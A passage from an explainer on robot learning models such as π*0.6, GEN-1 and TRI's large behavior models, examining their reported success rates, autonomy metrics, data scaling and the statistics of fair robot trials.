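The main measure was *throughput*, the number of tasks completed successfully per hour. A robot that makes 20 attempts an hour and succeeds in 80% of them has a throughput of 16. Raising its success rate to 90% increases that to 18, and then also cutting each attempt from three minutes to two increases it to 27. Throughput is useful to a business because a robot that always succeeds but takes half an hour per shirt isn't worth having. However, a failure lowers throughput only by the time it wastes, so spilling the coffee counts no more than running out of time.

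After practice, success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. Practice more than doubled throughput for espresso and varied laundry, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations. For T-shirts and shorts, the first round of practice brought success above 90%, and two rounds together raised throughput by 50%. Box assembly got slower after the first round, then reached twice its original throughput after the second. By then the robot folded about 90% of boxes within the time limit and labelled about as many, but it had more trouble placing them on the stack. Most of the failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

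It is unclear how much more reliable the espresso robot became. Amin and colleagues write that practice cut failures by about half, though in one place they say more than half. Physical Intelligence wrote in its announcement that the success rate more than doubled. If the robot ended at, say, 92%, halving the failures means it started at 84%, while more than doubling the success rate means it started below 46%. In that case, both accounts can be right only if failures fell by much more than half.

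Amin and colleagues also tried to remove one fault. They laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down, and counted only folds with the collar facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text attributes this to practice without human corrections, but the appendix lists about 1,000 attempts without corrections and 658 with them. The result is therefore good evidence that Recap can remove a known fault, but weaker evidence that it can do so without human corrections.

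The company also ran the robot for long periods. According to the paper, it made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, but the announcement gives the hours as 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, which would be 18 hours. The robot also folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home over more than two hours, and built and labelled 59 chocolate boxes in a working factory. These runs are much longer than the π0.5 trials and are some evidence that the system keeps working. But the company doesn't report how many drinks the robot made or how many failed, so the length of the espresso run doesn't show how reliably it made good coffee.

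### A laundry robot at a commercial cleaner

In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) published an account by its partner Weave Robotics of a robot folding customers' clothes at a San Francisco laundromat. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* identifies the laundromat as Sea Breeze Cleaners and attributes the 92% autonomy figure to Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence.

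The robot ran π0.6, the model that π*0.6 builds on, after ordinary fine-tuning on examples. It had not practised with Recap, so the deployment doesn't test that method, but it does show how well a robot trained by imitation can do paid work when people are available to help.

Weave's chart shows "autonomy as percentage of total time". At 92%, remote specialists would be in control for a little under five minutes of every hour. This differs from a success rate, which is a share of tasks. If a load of 60 garments takes three hours to fold, 8% of that time is about 14 minutes of remote control. If a specialist steps in for a minute at a time, 14 garments may need help, and the robot folds only 46 of the 60 (77%) on its own. If one tangled shirt takes up all 14 minutes, the robot folds 59 (98%) on its own. The chart would show 92% in both cases, and it doesn't measure how neat the folds are.

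Time is also an awkward measure because a slower robot can score higher. If the robot spends an extra half hour missing the same sleeve and nobody steps in, that half hour counts as autonomous.

Weave's other figures are more informative because they count events in a full load of laundry. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to π0.6's pretraining, interventions fell by 50%, and runs of two or more missed grasps fell by 42%. Ultra, a second partner, packs customers' orders in warehouses and reports 96.4% autonomy over a full shift. Its staff step in when the model gets stuck, and recordings of their help go into training the next version.

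Weave now sells home robots. eWeek's *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* describes Isaac 0, a stationary machine that does most folds itself but gets brief help from remote specialists. Its predecessors had folded thousands of pounds of laundry at businesses over several months. A New Atlas writer objected that Weave's marketing for Isaac 0 was indistinguishable from marketing for a fully autonomous robot. In July 2026, Weave launched a $7,999 wheeled model that also tidies up (Popa, 2026, *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*).

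### Fast practice for precise movements

Recap retrains the whole model after each batch of attempts. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), also from Physical Intelligence, describes a quicker method for the few seconds of a job that need the most precision, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw. The method leaves the large model unchanged and trains two small networks alongside it, which can learn from each attempt while practice continues.

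They begin by compressing the large model's internal numbers into one short list, the RL token. One network does the compressing and another tries to rebuild the original numbers from the result, which forces the token to keep the important information. A small network called the *actor* then receives the token, the state of the robot's joints and the movements that the large model proposes. It outputs an edited version, ten movements at a time. A second small network, the *critic*, estimates how likely the edited movements are to lead to success. The researchers train the actor to make this quantity as small as possible:

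−Q(x, a) + λ‖a − ã‖²

- Q(x, a) is the critic's score for the movements a in the situation x.
- ã stands for the movements that the large model proposed.
- λ sets how heavily the actor pays for departing from them.

The second term matters because the critic's early scores are inaccurate, and an actor guided only by them would try many useless movements. When Xu and colleagues removed this term, performance fell more than when they removed any other part of the method.

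Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports tests of four jobs: driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Each job had 50 trials, which began just before the difficult part. Practice raised the success rate with the screw from 20% to 65%. The base model was already reliable with the Ethernet cable, but practice cut its median from 228 steps (about 4.6 seconds) to 66 (about 1.3 seconds). Expert teleoperators took 2.9 seconds.

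The base model tended to approach the socket, back away and try again. After practice, the robot pushed the plug in with one smooth movement. If the plug caught, the robot kept pressing and wiggled it. None of the demonstrations included the wiggle, so imitation alone would not be expected to produce it. This is fairly direct evidence that practice can teach a robot things its demonstrations didn't show.

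Success rates were lower when the robot had to do the whole job, including picking up the screwdriver. Small errors in the earlier stages left it in worse positions for the precise part, which is the accumulation of errors that Ross and colleagues describe. Practice still clearly improved on the base model, but even in the easier test the robot failed with about one screw in three.

### What practice costs

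The Ethernet training took two hours and produced 15 minutes of robot data. The rest of the time went to resets, such as returning the cable to its starting position, and other overhead. People also had to mark each attempt as a success or failure and decide when to switch from the large model to the small one.

Recap needs the same kinds of help on a larger scale. The espresso robot's 843 practice attempts would take up to 47 hours at 200 seconds each, not counting resets. A household that drinks four espressos a day would need about seven months to give a robot that much practice, and would have to clean up after the failures.

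The robot also has to practise each job separately, since hundreds of attempts at making coffee do little to improve its box folding. However, a single later model, π0.7, roughly matched the specialist models that had practised each job, after training partly on their attempts. A company might therefore pay for the practice once and use the result in every robot it sells.

Practice reduces mistakes only in the situations that come up during practice, so a different coffee machine in a new home could undo some of the gain. The robot folded 50 items in a new home, which suggests that its laundry skills carry over reasonably well, perhaps because shirts vary less between homes than kitchens do. But that was one run in one home, with no count of failures. Amin and colleagues report no similar test for espresso, so the success rate above 90% applies to the setup on which the robot practised.

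Practising in the customer's own home would deal with the mismatch, but the robot would also make its mistakes there. Recap rewards speed and finishing the job, with no separate penalty for hitting somebody. A person could mark an attempt as a failure if the arm swung too close to a child, but that would count the same as running out of time. The rarest dangerous movements would probably never come up during practice, so the robot would have no examples of them to learn from.

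## GEN-1: what 99% success means

π*0.6 succeeded more than 90% of the time at most of its tasks after hundreds of practice attempts at each. In April 2026 another American company, Generalist, announced a model that it says succeeds 99% of the time at several simple tasks, with only about an hour of robot data for each. The announcement, *GEN-1*, calls this "mastery" and argues that it makes a broad range of work commercially viable. Whether 99% is good enough for a home depends on how many trials produced the figure, how many steps a chore has and what happens when a step fails.

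### Training on people instead of robots

Teleoperation produces slow, hesitant recordings, partly because the operator can't feel what the gripper touches. Generalist collects its data without a robot. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes the company's "data hands", pincers that people wear during manual work to record images and small movements. By April the company had collected more than half a million hours of recordings. Generalist's earlier announcement, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025), lists homes, bakeries, laundromats, warehouses and factories among its recording sites.

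GEN-1's pretraining included no robot data. The model controls a robot for the first time during fine-tuning, so it has to learn to use the arm and do the task at the same time, from about an hour of data. π0 needed at least 5 hours per task. Generalist also uses reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model, and prefers to call GEN-1 a system. Generalist doesn't say whether the robot's own practice attempts count towards the hour.

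### The comparison with earlier models

Generalist gives success rates for three tasks:

| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The company's headline averages of 19%, 64% and 99% exactly match the averages for these three tasks, so they probably don't cover a wider set. Generalist concedes that some other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

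The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pretraining helps, because the two models share a design and only one was pretrained. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret. GEN-1 had roughly twice as much data as GEN-0, but its failures fell 36-fold, and the company had also changed the training methods and the way the model runs. GEN-0 had also peaked at 99% in certain cases, when Generalist combined large-scale pretraining with ample task-specific data (more than 550 hours in the full set). GEN-1's main advance may therefore be how little robot data it needs to reach 99%.

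Generalist doesn't report how many trials it ran or exactly what counted as a success. If the robot failed once in 100 trials, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7%. For GEN-0 the company ran blind tests, but it mentions none for these comparisons. (Toyota Research Institute's blind robot trials show how to compare two policies fairly.)

GEN-1 is also fast. It folded a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 took about 34 seconds with identical boxes. The clock starts when the robot touches the box to fold it and stops when the fold is complete, so the time excludes fetching and stacking.

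### What an unbroken run shows

Generalist also shows six runs in which robots work for long periods without a person stepping in. In one, a robot sorts car parts into kits for more than an hour. Generalist gives counts for the other five, which allow a rough estimate of reliability.

Suppose the robot fails each attempt with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

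(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Task | Successes in a row | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.4% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3.0% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 1.5% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% |

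(Generalist gives the last four counts as "over" these numbers, so the true limits are slightly lower.)

The shirt run is too short to establish a 99% success rate, though it is consistent with one. A robot that failed on one shirt in 30 would still have about a 5% chance of folding 86 in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 straight successes, and only the block run is clearly that long. A robot with a 99% success rate would pack 1,800 blocks in a row about once in 70 million tries, so GEN-1 must do far better than 99% on this task, at least under the conditions in the video.

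Elite Robots (2026), a maker of robot arms that worked with Generalist on GEN-1, advertises these runs next to a mean time between failures of 100,000 hours. That figure describes how often the arm's hardware fails, such as its motors and joints, not how often the policy makes mistakes, such as dropping a phone.

### Why a run chosen for display supports less

The rule of three assumes that someone decided which attempts to count before seeing the results. A company choosing videos for an announcement will choose good ones. A robot that succeeds 97% of the time has only a 7% chance of folding 86 shirts in a row, but if the company films 20 such sessions, the chance that at least one is perfect rises to 78%. Generalist doesn't say how many runs it recorded, so the limits in the table are best read as assuming that it recorded only one run of each task.

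The attempts aren't independent either. Two hundred attempts with the same box design, table and lamp repeatedly test one situation. If the policy fails whenever sunlight falls across the camera, an evening run won't reveal it. A run "without intervention" may also include poor work, since nobody has to step in when a shirt comes out crooked.

Results from another company, Dyna Robotics, suggest how much this matters. Dyna has robots working in hotels, restaurants and laundromats, and it compared its production model, Dyna-1, with a new one, Dyna-2. According to gmagazine's summary of the company's August 2026 technical report, both models had pass rates near 100% on the company's own premises. At customer sites that neither model had trained on, Dyna-2 passed 87% of the time and Dyna-1 46%. On-site operators who had played no part in developing the models did the grading. GEN-1 may do better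 than Dyna-1 at new sites, but Generalist's announcement has no comparable figures.

### How failures add up over a chore

Folding one box is a single task for GEN-1, but a household chore can contain many tasks of about that size. If a robot completes each step with probability s and can't repair its mistakes, it completes a chore of k steps with probability sᵏ. For 20 steps at 99%:

0.99²⁰ = 0.82

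If a chore takes 20 independent steps and the robot succeeds at each one 99% of the time, the rate Generalist reports, it would fail at nearly one chore in five. At 90% per step, it would finish only 12% of its chores. To finish 99% of them, it would need to succeed at 99.95% of steps, which means a failure rate one-twentieth of the reported rate.

A robot that carries out 50 steps a day with a 99% success rate on each step fails once every two days on average, or about 180 times a year. Some of those failures will be minor, such as dropping a sock on the floor, but the owner has to deal with each one.

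The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because robots can sometimes recover from a failed step. In Generalist's car-parts task, when a washer slipped in the gripper, the robot could put it down and pick it up again, wedge it partly into its slot to get a better grip, or pass it to the other hand. If a robot detected and fixed nine out of ten failed steps, its effective failure rate would drop to 0.1%. It would then finish 98% of 20-step chores, and the owner would face a problem only once every 20 days. But the calculation also ignores the way an early mistake can make later steps harder, which makes it optimistic. The BEHAVIOR challenge directly measures success on whole chores, using long simulated ones.

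### Testing whether serious harm is rare

The same reasoning applies to injuries, but with much larger numbers. Let λ be the average number of serious injuries per hour of operation. If injuries happen independently and at a steady rate, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives

T = 3/λ

An hour without an injury therefore shows only that the robot seriously injures people less than three times an hour.

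| Rate to rule out | Injury-free hours needed | One robot running non-stop | 1,000 robots, two hours a day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One injury per 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 15 days |
| One injury per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 months |
| One injury per million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 years |

Even one serious injury per million hours may be too many. If a million homes each ran a robot for two hours a day, two people would be seriously hurt every day at that rate. A single injury during the test raises the required test time from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million.

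Most of the test hours would also have to take place around people, pets and clutter, because a year of packing phones in an empty room can't show whether a robot would hit a child. That testing would expose people to the robot before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

Software updates also limit the evidence, which strictly applies only to the policy that was tested. A retrained policy may behave differently in some rare situation. Generalist announced GEN-1's successor four months after GEN-1. In four months, 1,000 robots working two hours a day would accumulate about 240,000 hours, enough to rule out injury rates above one per 80,000 hours but not lower rates. To support a stricter claim, a company would have to keep the same model for years or find evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as proof that the arm is too light and slow to do serious damage whatever the policy outputs.

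### When improvisation becomes a liability

Generalist counts improvisation as part of mastery, along with reliability and speed. GEN-1 has shaken a bag to settle an object inside it and reached for falling objects without being specifically trained to do either. The company also writes that what a robot should not do may matter more than what it must do, and that unplanned behaviour can be "at times a liability". For example, a robot that usefully catches a falling phone might also grab at a falling kitchen knife beside somebody's hand.

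Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes GEN-1's successor, which can attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data raised this to 83%. When the researchers trained it to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush and then gave it a banana instead, it swept with the banana. In another test, the robot removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl, put the block in and sometimes put the paper back. Some versions that had learned only to place one block in one bowl went on to sort blocks by colour.

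All of this is harmless with blocks, but a robot that tidies beyond its instructions could throw away a note or put somebody's medicine in the wrong place, and its owner might not find out for days. Generalist reports that GEN-1.5 improvises more often than GEN-1, and that the behaviour gets stronger with less fine-tuning. The quick learning that would make such a robot convenient at home therefore seems to come with more behaviour that nobody requested. Improvisation also makes testing harder, because testers cannot list the improvised actions beforehand.

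### The case for more data

Generalist expects further pretraining to bring more tasks up to this standard. In its GEN-0 announcement the company declared that robotics was no longer limited by data, since it was already adding more than 10,000 hours a week. It had found that, for a large enough model, error falls predictably as the data grows:

L(D) = (Dc / D)^α

Here L is the model's error in predicting the next movement on a given job after fine-tuning, D is the number of recordings in pretraining, and Dc and α are constants the researchers fit to their measurements. The curve fit their results for every job they measured. More pretraining also raised success rates on real robots. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data increased, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. The quality and variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

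Other groups have since found similar patterns. *EgoScale* (2026) describes a policy trained on 20,854 hours of first-person video of people using their hands, labeled with their hand movements. The prediction error fell steadily with more video and closely tracked performance on real robots. According to NVIDIA's summary, pretraining improved the average success rate by 54% over a policy without it.

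Dyna Robotics trained versions of Dyna-2 on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of human video. It then fine-tuned each version on 14 robot tasks, with at most 10 hours of robot data per task. As the hours of video increased, the average score rose from 20% to 28%, 45% and 53%. The company now plans for 10 million hours.

In November 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA presented GR00T 2, a *world action model*, which predicts future camera images as well as the robot's movements. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that GR00T 2's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as NVIDIA added up to about 403,000 hours of human video. On 50 tasks that were new to the robot, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time without a demonstration and 95% after five demonstrations. It also tried to assemble three kinds of toy, 100 times each, and succeeded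 97 or 98 times with each kind. Because these counts include the failures, they are more informative than an unbroken run of successes.

These results strongly support the claim that more human data makes robots better, but they don't show that it will remove the last failures. In Dyna's tests, a thousand times as much data cut the movement error on unfamiliar robots by only about a third. On Dyna's fitted curve, where α is about 0.07, halving the error would take roughly 17,000 times as much data. Success rates can rise much faster than the error falls, and less smoothly. No version of Dyna-2 trained on up to 100,000 hours turned the key in a lockbox, but the version trained on a million hours did so 90% of the time. Dyna couldn't have predicted that jump from the smooth curve, and for the same reason a company can't use the curve to work out how much data it needs to get from 99% to 99.95%.

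### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, believes that robotics is still extremely short of data. Goldberg (2025) makes this case in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*. Citing Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, he writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings and had taken just under a year to collect. At that pace, collecting a robot dataset as large as the vision-language one would take about 100,000 years.

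Goldberg doubts that the usual shortcuts will work. Simulation suits robots that walk or fly, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that simulators get wrong. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't recover precise finger movements from flat images. Teleoperation is tedious, and eight hours of it yield only eight hours of data, as Goldberg points out in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

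Goldberg proposes putting robots to work now and recording what they do. To make them reliable enough to sell, he would combine learned policies with conventional engineering, in which separate modules handle jobs such as planning a path around obstacles. Engineers can understand, test and replace each module separately, and can often guarantee what it does. His own company, Ambi Robotics, sells package-sorting machines built this way. They drop a package a few times an hour and people help out, but over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years' worth of data. Goldberg accepts that learned models will eventually overtake conventional engineering, but he disputes the timing. In an interview with UC Berkeley News, republished by The Robot Report, he said he doesn't expect humanoid butlers or surgeons even within ten years. He made the case again in January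 2026, in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, an interview with Jim Euchner.

Half a million hours is 57 years of continuous recording, or about 0.06% of Goldberg's figure. This comparison is tempting but weak because the units differ:

- Goldberg's years measure how long a person would take to read and look at existing material. Generalist's hours measure how long its recorders ran.
- A minute of reading covers a few hundred words. A minute of movement at GEN-1.5's rate of 100 commands a second contains 6,000 commands, though most are nearly identical to the one before.
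- Goldberg counts only video combined with a robot's motor commands. GEN-1's pretraining data has none of those, so on a strict reading it doesn't narrow his gap at all.

A better answer to Goldberg is that data collection could speed up. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting 100,000 years of recordings would take about 1,700 years, but if the weekly rate doubled every year, it would take about 11 years. Nobody knows whether robots need 100,000 years of recordings. GEN-1 mastered a few simple tasks with far less, but Goldberg expects general physical skill to require more data than language did.

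Results from 2026 count against his pessimism about video. Dyna kept its movement-labelled data fixed at 50,000 hours and added up to 50,000 hours of unlabelled video, which cut the error on unfamiliar robots by almost two-thirds. Physical Intelligence has also found that π0.5 could learn skills that appeared only in human recordings, with no special mechanism to transfer them. However, most of this footage is first-person, which makes it easier to learn from than a typical YouTube clip. His case for conventional engineering is still open, because neither Generalist nor Dyna compares its model with an engineered system doing the same job.

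Alongside the editorial, Science Robotics published a debate, *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus argued that physics provides clean models for controlled settings, but that nobody can write equations for folding laundry or working safely beside a person. Her lab records volunteers cooking, including where they look and how hard their fingertips press. Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As the training data covered more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that programmers used to code by hand.

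Leslie Kaelbling replied that without models "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't", and that safety-critical uses need more than trial and error. Rare harms support her objection, since finding them by trial and error would take millions of hours. Aude Billard added that real-world robot data is scarce and that tasks vary endlessly. Frank Park thought principles of motion and force could guide which data to collect. Animesh Garg favoured combining models with data, having found that robots trained only on raw data struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could anticipate. Tedrake also expected robotics to need both, but said it was unsettled which should lead.

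### Brooks on the missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, who built humanoids at MIT and later sold two-armed robots to factories, objects to the kind of data companies collect. His *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) compares training robot hands with earlier successes of machine learning. Speech recognition improved enormously once networks learned from raw examples, but engineers had first decided what the networks would receive. They cut the sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using decades of telephone research on what listeners need to understand speech.

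People constantly adjust their grip according to what the touch sensors in their hands feel, and video doesn't record this. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that learning from demonstrations involves no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and precision of perhaps 1 to 3 centimetres. Folding a towel works because it doesn't require touch, force feedback, fine finger control or high precision. If Brooks is right, companies such as Figure and Tesla, which train humanoids on video of people, could collect a million more hours and still lack the touch and force data they need. Scientific American quotes his forecast that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from profitable use. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA was more optimistic in March 2025, calling it "a few-years-away problem".

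GEN-1's training data partly addresses this objection. People wearing the pincers can feel what they are handling, so their recorded movements reflect touch, for instance when they ease off as a phone touches the edge of its case. But Generalist doesn't say whether the pincers record force, and a robot would need to sense the same contact to respond as a person does.

The strong version of Brooks's claim now looks doubtful. GEN-1 fits phones into cases, which takes better than centimetre precision, and Dyna-2 turns keys after pretraining on human video. Dyna-2 also scored 50% at unscrewing bottle caps with two many-jointed hands, after about ten minutes of robot demonstrations. But most people can do this without looking, and 易 lists touch and precise handling among the problems general models have yet to solve. One test Brooks borrows from Holson is to hang up a dress shirt that starts with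 one sleeve inside out and fasten at least one button. Generalist has trained GEN-0 on buttoning and hanging clothes, but it published prediction errors for that task and no success rate.

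## Toyota Research Institute's blind robot trials

Generalist gave few details of how it compared GEN-1 with GEN-0. Toyota Research Institute (TRI) designed a study to make such comparisons fair. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) tested whether a policy does a job better if it first trains on hundreds of other tasks. It mostly did, but many of the differences were so small that a test of the usual size would have missed them.

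### What the team compared

A *large behavior model* (LBM) is a policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks. The team pretrained its model on about 1,695 hours of recordings, including about 1,150 hours from public collections. TRI recorded the other 545 hours, which cover 532 tasks, mostly by teleoperating its own robots. Like π0, the model turns random noise into a chunk of movements, but its language component is much smaller than a VLA's.

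For each test task, the team compared up to three policies:

- a single-task policy, which had the same network design but trained from scratch on demonstrations of that task only;
- the pretrained model with no further training; and
- the pretrained model after fine-tuning on the task's demonstrations.

The single-task and fine-tuned policies used the same demonstrations, so a consistent gap between them points to the pretraining.

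Two robot arms at a table did eight real tasks. Three were short tasks, such as turning a mug the right way up, that appeared in the pretraining data. The other five were long and new. In one, the robot had to core an apple, take a knife from a pot and unsheathe it, slice the apple, wipe the knife and put it back. Another 24 tasks were simulated.

The team also tested the policies under distribution shift. It ran some tasks at a robot station that had supplied no fine-tuning data for them, and in other tests it used unfamiliar objects and added clutter. In simulation it changed the lighting, colours and camera positions. Each policy had 50 real trials or about 200 simulated ones per task and condition. In total, the team ran 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

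### Blinding, random order and matched starts

If a researcher tests an old policy in the morning and a new one in the afternoon, the new one might do better because the light changed or a mug was closer to the gripper. The researcher might also give the new policy a few extra seconds to finish because they hope it will win.

To match the starting positions, the TRI team overlaid a picture of the intended scene on the operator's live camera image, and the operator moved the objects until the two lined up. Each policy then had one trial from that position, in random order, before the operator set up the next position. A change in the light during the day would therefore affect all the policies about equally.

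The operators were also *blinded*, meaning they didn't know which policy was running. This was especially important because they decided when to end each real-world trial. They scored each one by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people checked about 27% of the scores and disagreed with the operators about whether the robot had succeeded in 2.3% of the trials they checked.

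### More success, less data and some weak results

When the team pooled the tasks, the fine-tuned model beat the single-task policies on real robots and in simulation, under both usual and changed conditions. Results for individual tasks were less clear. The table counts the tests in which the fine-tuned model had a higher success rate by a statistically significant margin:

| Tasks | Usual conditions | Changed conditions |
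|---|---|---|
| In the pretraining data, real | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| In the pretraining data, simulated | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| New and simple, simulated | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New and complex, real | 2 of 5 | – |
| New and complex, simulated | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

(The five real tests under changed conditions reuse the three short tasks.)

The fine-tuned model beat the single-task policies on 3 of the 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions and on 10 when conditions changed, which is the best evidence that pretraining makes a policy more robust. Both kinds of policy generally did worse under the changed conditions, but the single-task policies' performance fell further. On the hardest tasks, full success was so rare that scores for partial completion were more informative. By that measure, the fine-tuned model was ahead on four of the five complex real-world tasks.

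Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations a new task needed. The team estimates that the fine-tuned model matched a single-task policy with one-third to one-fifth of the task data. The team's public dataset, *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2026), lists 229 demonstrations for one real-world task, setting a breakfast table. With 15% of them, or about 34, the fine-tuned model got further through the task than a single-task policy trained on all 229. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported a reduction of "up to 80 percent", the top of the team's range. These figures don't count the 1,695 hours of pretraining, which is only worthwhile for someone who wants the robot to learn many tasks.

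Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model was significantly worse than the single-task policies in three of the eight real tests of short tasks and indistinguishable from them in the other five. The team partly blames the small language component, which made the model unreliable at following instructions. For households, this is probably the study's most discouraging result, since few owners will record dozens of demonstrations for every chore.

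The fine-tuned model did worse than the single-task policy on one simulated task under each set of conditions. In one of these tasks, turning a cup upside down, the robot never moved from its starting position in 89 of 200 trials.

After the tests, the team found that its software had rescaled some of the pretraining data with the wrong constants. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team tested a corrected model only in simulation. The correction made little difference under usual conditions and helped under changed ones, so the published results may slightly understate the benefit of pretraining. The team also didn't account for luck in training, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Retraining the same policy from a different random start might give a better or worse result, and 50 more trials of the original policy wouldn't reveal that.

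*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, a later paper from the institute by Lin, Arora and colleagues, still describes the available robot data as too narrow for these models to generalise well.

### Why ten trials are too few

Suppose one policy succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and another in 6 of 10. A *confidence interval* gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

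[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The table applies it to the same two success rates in tests of different sizes:

| Trials per policy | 80% observed | 60% observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–94% | 31–83% |
| 50 | 67–89% | 46–72% |
| 200 | 74–85% | 53–67% |

With ten trials each, the intervals overlap so much that the result is almost no evidence of which policy is better. Two policies that each have a true success rate of 70% would differ by at least two successes in ten about 46% of the time. If the true rates were 80% and 60%, the worse policy would match or beat the better one about 22% of the time.

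Two policies can differ even if their intervals overlap, however. At 50 trials the intervals still overlap slightly, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.03, so two equally good policies would produce a gap at least that large only about 3% of the time.

The number of trials to plan for depends on the size of the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 80% and 60%, with a 5% risk of a false positive, each policy needs about

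n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

trials. At five minutes per trial, including the reset, testing both policies would take about 13 hours for one task. To separate 80% from 70%, each policy would need about 290 trials. With TRI's 50 real trials, the chance of detecting a gap between 80% and 60% on any one task is only around 60%, so some of the ties in its results probably hide real differences. (These formulas are for comparing success rates. Ruling out a rare failure is a different problem, for which the rule of three is more useful.)

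The TRI team concludes that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise", which seems fair because ten or twenty trials per policy is common. Giving robots partial credit helps somewhat, since a score out of eight provides more information than a yes or no.

### Stopping a test early

Running 78 trials of each policy is wasteful if one is obviously better after 15. But an experimenter who keeps checking, and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, is more likely to mistake luck for a real difference. With five evenly spaced checks, a test with a nominal 5% risk of a false positive has an actual risk of about 14%.

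*Sequential testing* solves this by making the rule for stopping part of the test. A simple version works like a series of bets. The experimenter runs the new and old policies from the same starting position and ignores every pair of trials in which both succeed or both fail. If the policies are equally good, each remaining pair is a coin toss. The experimenter starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new policy succeeds, and halves it whenever only the old one does. A fair coin toss leaves the score unchanged on average, because

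½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1

A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The experimenter can therefore check the score after every pair, stop once it reaches 20 and declare the new policy better, with a false-positive risk of at most 5%.

If one policy wins eight pairs in a row, that is enough to conclude it is better. The test takes about 12 pairs on average if the true success rates are 90% and 20%, and about 70 if they are 80% and 60%. When the test stops early, the measured gap tends to be too large, so the method is better for finding which policy is ahead than for measuring by how much.

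*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a more efficient sequential test for comparing robot policies. The TRI team also used a sequential test, but mainly to protect against false positives, since it ran all the planned trials rather than stopping early. When it compared three policies, it made each of the three pairwise tests stricter to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%.

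*AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to ranking many policies, and can use simulated results as a starting guess. However, the researchers found that current simulators only weakly predict how policies perform on real robots across large and varied sets of tasks.

### VLA-REPLICA: a test that others can rebuild

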